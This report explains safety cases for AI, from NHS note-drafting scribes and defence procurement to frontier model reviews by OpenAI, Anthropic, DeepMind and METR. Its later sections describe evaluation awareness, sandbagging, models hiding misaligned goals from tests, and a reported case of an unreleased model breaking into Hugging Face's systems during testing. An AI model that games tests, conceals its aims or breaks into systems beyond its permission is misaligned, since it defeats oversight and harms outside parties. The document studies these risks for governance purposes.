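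When a safety case is a condition of purchase, the customer also judges it. A hospital knows its own clinics better than a regulator does, and it can turn down a weak argument without proving that the supplier broke a law. But the hospital also wants the product, often soon, and it loses most of its leverage once staff depend on the product. Its refusal protects only its own patients, because the supplier can offer the same product to another hospital.

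### Two safety cases for one product

The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses two standards, both introduced in 2009 and last revised in 2018. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT product, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use. Each requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, explains that the manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each customer must write its own. According to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), the manufacturer must make its report available to the organisation receiving the product.

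The manufacturer and the buyer each need a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the product. Officers typically get only 9 to 12 hours of training, according to Oskrochi and colleagues, although they may have to challenge senior managers during a purchase. The standard doesn't specify whether the registration has to be British, so Safehand warns that a manufacturer's officer may know nothing of how the NHS works.

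NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the present versions of the standards. This duty is weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they call the standards a legal requirement. Since July 2025 the law has allowed standards to be made binding on these bodies, and since February 2026 on IT suppliers too. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the two standards. Until then, a hospital that wants to hold a supplier to DCB0129 should write it into the contract.

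### A note-drafting tool from tender to use

An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. Under NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), suppliers applying to join a national registry submit demonstration videos, evidence of benefit in the NHS, a document on the model's accuracy and bias, and the NHS's general assessment form, which covers DCB0129. Staff check that the application is complete, but they do not assure the product's safety. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in July 2026 and left all assurance decisions to the local buyer.

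The registry notice of February 2026 also required scribes to be registered as low-risk medical devices. In July the device regulator, the MHRA, decided that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). A scribe that also offers possible diagnoses is a device, even if it is labelled administrative, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. DCB0129 applies in both cases, but if a scribe is not a device, the hospital may be the first outside organisation to examine its safety argument.

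NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells a hospital buying an AI scribe to appoint a clinical safety officer, ask the supplier for its safety case report and evidence of accuracy, and write its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan.

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The note records a disease that the patient only feared | The model misreads a hypothetical remark | The clinician checks the draft |
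| An allergy is missing | The software struggles with the patient's accent | Trials with local patients |
| The note ends up in another patient's record | Staff copy text between two programs | A direct link to the patient record |
| Drafts get worse after an update | The supplier changes the language model | An audit before and after the change |

The first entry shows why the hospital needs its own case. Suppose the supplier finds a serious error in 1 of every 200 drafts, and the clinics produce 2,000 notes a week, so about 10 drafts a week contain a serious error. If clinicians catch 90% of them, one gets into a patient's record each week. If clinicians come to trust the tool and catch only 60%, four do, even though the software hasn't changed. The supplier can measure how often the tool makes errors, but the hospital has to find out how often its own staff miss them.

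The guidance allows a pilot of up to four months, but the supplier must still meet the standards during it. A pilot that short may end before clinicians get careless, so the hospital should repeat the measurement later. NHS England also wants hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Hospitals have a strong incentive to do so, because a patient may be able to sue them even when the supplier was at fault.

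### How many products have the documents?

No central body checks whether NHS organisations hold these safety cases. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and boards that plan local care. They asked how many digital health products each organisation used, and how many of those had both safety case reports, only one, or neither. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a total number of products. Together they reported 14,747 deployments, counting each product once for every organisation that used it.

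| Safety case reports held | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. In the median organisation, about a quarter of products had both reports. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every product they used, and the largest of these had 50 products.

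Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* repeated the study's headline figure of more than 10,000 products without a safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues counted 5,982 and extrapolated the rest by applying roughly the same rate to organisations that had not given full answers. The organisations disagreed about what counts as a health IT product; some trusts reported three and one reported 1,115. The survey covers all kinds of health software and gives no separate figure for AI. Two of its four authors sell clinical safety services and stand to gain if hospitals act on the findings.

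Even so, the gap is too wide for these weaknesses to explain. The survey also did not assess the quality of the safety cases, and Oskrochi and colleagues know of some that were barely altered templates or copies of another organisation's work. The share of products with a good safety case is therefore probably even lower.

Some buyers had not asked for the manufacturer's documents during procurement. One organisation said this was because suppliers "should provide this by default". Others review older systems only after a serious incident or when they upgrade them. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that software which has run for years without trouble probably carries less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues cite QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, as a counterexample. A coding error in one supplier's version went unnoticed from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000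 people. The RAF had likewise treated the Nimrod's 30 years of service as a sign that it was safe.

NHS England is now reviewing both standards. Participants in its 2025 focus groups wanted them to stay mandatory, but thought that the current ways of enforcing them were inadequate and that they covered AI poorly. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether old systems could rely partly on a record of safe use.

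Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety case reports. This would probably achieve more than another rewording of the standards. A hospital could see at once that a report was missing, and when one safety officer found a flaw, every other buyer could learn of it.

### What a military supplier must deliver

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on contracts more openly. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Defence Standard 00-056, sets out duties that a contract can impose on a supplier. The 2023 edition changed every "should" in its requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Bidders must list every clause and say whether they will meet it and, if not, why their alternative is acceptable. The agreed list becomes part of the contract.

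The supplier may then have to deliver several documents for different readers.

| Document | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety management plan | Sets out who will do which safety work, when and how |
| Hazard log report | Shows the hazards and whether they are under control |
| Safety case report | Informs the officials responsible for buying the system |
| Information set safety summary | Informs those who operate the system or connect it to others |
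| Command summary | Informs those responsible for the system in service |

The full safety case and the data behind it may stay with the supplier, but for as long as the contract and the law require, the supplier must keep enough information for others to review and repeat all the safety-related design and analysis. For a system that uses machine learning, this would mean keeping training data, test data and old versions of the model. The standard warns that large, fast-changing data sets will be hard to preserve, and tells suppliers to discuss very high costs with the ministry.

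The standard requires that an independent safety auditor, "if one is appointed", get reasonable access to this information. The ministry appoints the auditor, which avoids the conflict of interest of a supplier picking its own. The supplier can argue that the remaining risk is low enough, but only an accountable person in the ministry may accept that risk.

The standard also acknowledges that a contract cannot enforce a safety culture. In the Nimrod case, requiring more documents by contract would not have made the reviewers read them.

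### Who approves military AI

A second document, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires the ministry's own staff to add the risks from AI to the wider system's safety case. They must also make suppliers demonstrate their competence and document where training and test data came from. A supplier that builds on someone else's software must argue that this does not undermine confidence in the result.

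Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. Critical and severe risks go to the Ministry of Defence's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and moderate and minor ones stay within the part of the ministry concerned. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry now has a senior officer responsible for these rules.

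The rating that determines the level of approval is based on the risk that remains after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. A project team that overrates its safeguards can therefore keep the decision away from more senior people who might have questioned them. The ministry should base the level of approval on the risk before safeguards, at least for weapons.

JSP 936 also calls itself an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools it depends on were unfinished. It tells projects that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, advises suppliers that the handbook calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model's performance. The handbook's templates include a "model card" for a model's purpose, performance and limits,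 and a "system card" for the system around it.

### Testing again after an update

Suppose an army buys a drone that delivers supplies and chooses its own landing spot. The supplier retrains the software with pictures of snow and runs the old and new versions on the same 500 test scenes. The old version chooses a safe spot in 480 scenes and the new one in 490. But six of the new version's ten failures are in scenes that the old version handled correctly, including two with people near the landing spot. The update has therefore introduced a danger that the safety case had ruled out, even though it reduced the total number of failures.

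JSP 936 therefore requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour after an update. It also requires the ministry to monitor performance in use and confirm that the surroundings still match those it approved the system for. If the supply contract includes support, Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety committee, normally including both the ministry and the supplier, to approve each change before anyone installs it. For the drone, the committee should ask about the six new failures before it considers the average.

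This works only if each update is a distinct version that someone can test. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends that early machine-learning systems in military aircraft stay fixed after training, and warns that safety functions that adapt during use would be very hard to certify. It also suggests surrounding the AI with conventional software that limits what the aircraft can do. A height limit, for instance, would stay the same however often the supplier retrained the model.

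### The American rule for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense relies more on senior approval and testing. Its Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most such weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and similar approval before the forces use them. Some weapons that defend bases or ships under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

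The directive requires realistic tests, including tests against an adversary who adapts. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the department must test it again. The relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. Good logs would help meet this requirement, but it gives outsiders no right to read them. The directive doesn't require a safety case, so reviewers may have test results and plans but no overall argument that these show the weapon is safe.

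One clear advantage of the American directive over JSP 936 is that the type of weapon triggers the senior review, so a confident project team cannot avoid it by rating its own safeguards highly. But the directive is department policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A December 2024 law at least requires regular reports to Congress on approvals and deployments of these weapons until the end of 2029.

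Testing also depends on having enough staff. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to be cut from 94 staff to 46. A customer that evaluates its own purchases can weaken the evaluation in this way without changing the rule that requires it.

### Contract terms for logs and model changes

A safety case describes a product at the time of sale, so the contract has to require that it stay accurate afterwards. In its July 2026 letter to hospital leaders, NHS England says contracts should give buyers rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including "at AI model update milestones". JSP 936 says people drafting contracts should consider access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life. A hospital's contract for the scribe could turn these general aims into specific terms.

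| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Logs | The hospital can export every draft, the clinician's changes, the time and the model version without the supplier's help |
| Retention | The supplier keeps drafts and changes until the time limit for legal claims, and recordings for a shorter period |
| Audit | An auditor chosen by the hospital can inspect the evidence behind the safety case |
| Model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice, shares its test results and keeps the old version available |
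| Subcontractors | The same duties bind the company that provides the language model |
| Breach | The hospital can stop using the tool and withhold payment |

If a patient is harmed because a note omitted an allergy, the hospital needs a log of the clinician's changes to tell whether the scribe left the allergy out or the clinician deleted it. In England a patient generally has three years to bring a negligence claim, and a child has much longer. A log that the supplier deletes after 90 days would be useless in most such cases.

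Recordings are harder to deal with because they contain everything the patient said, but they are often the only way to tell whether a draft was accurate. In its guidance, NHS England tells buyers to ask how long a supplier keeps recordings, transcripts and final notes. Keeping a random sample of recordings for a few months, with patients properly informed, would allow audits without creating a permanent archive of private conversations.

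The term on model changes may be the most valuable. Suppose an update doubles the scribe's rate of serious errors from 1 in 200 drafts to 1 in 100. An audit of 200 notes would find one error on average before the update and two after it, too small a difference to distinguish reliably from chance. An audit of 2,000 notes would find about 10 before and 20 after. If the hospital investigated whenever it found 16 or more, it would catch the doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, but staff would have to check all 2,000 notes against recordings.

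Running both versions on the same few hundred recordings would be much less work, because a clinician need only check the drafts that differ in substance. The hospital can do this only if the contract gives it notice and access to both versions. The supplier needs the same terms from the company that provides its language model. Defence Standard 00-056 already requires contractors to pass the relevant safety duties down their supply chains.

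### Cost and trade secrets

Suppliers object to the cost, which is hardest on small firms. A maker of medical devices that already manages risk under the international standard ISO 14971 may see DCB0129 as the same work in another format. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises on health technology, says that doing both is not duplication because DCB0129 has its own obligations. This is only partly convincing, since the two standards share core principles and a supplier could use much of the same evidence for both. NHS England has accepted a similar complaint about its general assessment form and cut the number of questions by a quarter, according to NHS Innovation Service's *Updated NHS England Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form and guidance*.

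Hospitals could save more time by sharing work. If 100 hospitals buy the same AI scribe, they don't each need to discover that it confuses two drug names. They could start from a shared hazard log and add the risks specific to their own clinics. A safety case copied whole from another hospital would lack the local evidence that DCB0160 is meant to collect.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason not to publish a safety case than to withhold it from the customer. A hospital needs error rates, test methods and known faults, but it doesn't usually need the model's learned values or source code. Where an auditor needs to see more, Defence Standard 00-056 suggests a non-disclosure agreement and requires suppliers to declare unavoidable restrictions early. JSP 936 accepts that there can be good reasons to withhold information, but then calls for another way to achieve sufficient understanding.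 The best way is often to test the product on the buyer's own cases. If a supplier refuses both inspection and testing, the buyer would have to take the safety case on trust and should go elsewhere if it can.

Some buyers can find another supplier more easily than others. A hospital can choose from the 30 scribes on the registry, unless it wants the one built into its existing patient record system. A single hospital also has little power to change a large software company's standard contract, so NHS England would help most by negotiating these terms nationally.

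Suppliers sometimes set their own safety conditions. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits on use can conflict with military need. A real dispute arose in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by moving to exclude the company from its supply chain.

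## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A hospital can test a note-drafting tool on its own recordings before buying it, but no customer can check whether a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, would help someone attack a power grid. That judgement falls mostly to the company that trained the model. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have turned to safety cases for much the same reasons as Britain's offshore regulators did: the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and the developer knows it best.

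### No fixed use and few failures to count

The warehouse robot's safety case covered one building and speeds up to a set limit. A frontier model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, so its developer can't list every use. Developers therefore start from a few possible catastrophes, such as an attack on infrastructure or the development of a biological weapon, and ask whether the model could contribute to one.

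The severe harms that safety cases for frontier AI address are too rare to provide failure rates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard "no unacceptable cyber risk" instead of a number, which would suggest more rigour than the methods allow.

Tests of AI models are also harder to trust. Brakes work the same whether or not an engineer is watching, but a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model might also do badly at a dangerous task on purpose, which they call sandbagging.

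### The proposals of 2024

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make.

| Argument | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards |
| Control | The safeguards around the model would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will reliably behave well |
| Deference | AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe |

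Researchers have since sketched safety cases based on control protocols as well as on a model's inability to cause harm. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued that both companies and governments could use safety cases. The UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research programme that year, and its staff helped write the cyber template.

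### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument. Its tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text that a computer can check.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may spread before the developer reacts, and withdrawing a product is costly |
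| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice in finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Expert analysis of who might attack what, and how | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Scores on the chosen exercises predict this ability | Trials with people of known skill, and expert opinion | The developer may pick exercises that the model does badly at |
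| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Extra training, added tools, records of each run and independent review | Attackers may have better data or techniques, or the model may be sandbagging |

Suppose the developer gives participants 40 exercises. Non-experts with only a search engine solve 8 and apprentices solve 16, so the developer sets the limit at 16. Non-experts using the model solve 11. The model has helped them, but not enough to match the apprentices, so the claim holds.

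The developer must also test the model working alone, because an attacker could build it into an automated agent. If the model solves an exercise in 10% of attempts, a single run will usually fail, but an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Repeated attempts on a live power station might set off an alarm, but someone searching downloaded software for flaws can repeat the search many times without that risk.

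Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks first, on the assumption that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumption is risky because AI models often fail at simple tasks and succeed at harder ones. The claim about new kinds of attack is the weakest because its evidence is mostly a promise to react. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template attaches this evidence to the claim without an argument connecting the two. The promise is even weaker evidence when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't take every copy offline.

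The inability argument no longer holds for some models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, the company had relied on an unwritten inability argument that was wrong.

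### What the companies do now

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Its guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply earlier in development and call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case as "an aspirational north star", so the current documents may fall short of one.

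The guidelines described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* borrow several good ideas from older industries. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Any one of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, tests and internal use, which investigators could compare with the safety case. In September the company was still putting these rules into practice.

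Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has the structure of a safety case, with numbered claims, sub-claims and a list of limitations. It covers an internal model as well as released ones. The most developed part concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's walk-through on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic divides this risk into three types and treats each as a product of several factors.

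| Type of misalignment | Is it present? | Expected harm | Would Anthropic stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, staff have seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | No estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Less certain than for the type above | Low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to deceive the company's checks. If they can't, finding no bad behaviour is good evidence that there is little to find, but a model that can deceive the checks would make several favourable estimates wrong at once. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can fool every check, the combined figure is 0.95 × 0.1%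 + 5%, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low, up from very low in its previous report. It also became less confident in one supporting claim because of the Hugging Face break-in, which rightly counted as a defeater even though the model belonged to a competitor.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The September 2025 revision extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company has also published a case that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while evading oversight, but outside reviewers found unresolved defeaters in it.

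### What the EU code of practice requires in writing

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It requires developers to write a framework for managing risk across the company and a separate report on each model. They must normally give the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale in the EU.

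The model report comes close to a safety case. The developer must describe the model, its risk assessment and its safeguards, and justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which amounts to a list of defeaters, and include reports by independent evaluators. If the developer has reason to think the justification has been materially undermined, it must update the report.

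In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers model reporting under the code and the company's duties under California's frontier AI law. According to the framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released and, in some cases, of internal use where a model might get around oversight.

The full model reports go to officials, not the public, and are not due until a model's release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was not on sale, so such a report would not have prevented the incident.

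### What outside reviewers have found

The evaluation group METR has published more outside reviews of these documents than anyone else. Its first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts.

The most detailed review is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It accepted three of the four main supporting claims but was uncertain about the other, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

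METR thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. The main evidence for a limit on what the model could do alone was a small survey of Anthropic employees. Anthropic had also argued that the model was similar enough to its predecessor that it was probably safe too, but METR judged that the changes in training might be too large for that argument to hold. Waymo faces the same problem when it relies on mileage from an earlier software version.

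On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team wider access, like that of its employees. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms. It was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing.

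The first results of deeper access came in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave the public little means of checking METR's conclusion.

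OpenAI has followed with a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### Can the evidence carry the claims?

Goemans and colleagues expect the written reasoning in a safety case to reveal where people disagree, though supporters don't claim that a safety case proves a model safe. METR's reviews support this expectation. Anthropic had stated separately that its model could not hide its goals, so METR could dispute that claim while accepting others. With only a page of test scores, reviewers would first have had to guess how the company got from the scores to its conclusion.

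Critics answer that a clear argument can still rest on poor evidence. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release a model. The LessWrong walk-through also calls many of Anthropic's arguments "hand-wavy". Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence.

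The best defence of safety cases is that a company has to decide whether to release a model anyway, and a written argument helps to show which evidence is missing. For example, METR's doubts about hidden goals led it to recommend deeper study of evaluation awareness. But a safety case helps only if the company is willing to conclude that the risk is too high. A team told to write a case for release will tend to produce one, as the Nimrod's engineers did.

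Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers and a lawyer at York, support the method but say AI researchers have borrowed too little of it. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. They fear "paper safety" if developers train a model first and look for a justification afterwards. Goemans and colleagues had deliberately limited their template to decisions about release, a reasonable start in 2024. After the Hugging Face break-in, the York group clearly has the stronger argument, and OpenAI largely conceded the point by moving to cover training.

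The complaint that companies judge themselves is harder to answer. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. METR discloses its ties, and its published disagreements with Anthropic count in its favour. Companies also sometimes decide against their own interests. In September, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

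Internal checks such as dissent reports are of little use if staff fear for their jobs when they object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, told the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme, and Tomek Korbak had helped to write the cyber template. Their account is one side of an employment dispute.

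Only a law can fully answer the objection about authority. OpenAI itself supports mandatory national safety rules and two California bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. In the EU, the Commission can already demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and, if the risk is serious, restrict it or order it off the market. Officials could use those powers to read the evidence that companies redact for everyone else, but the AI Office would need people who can judge it.
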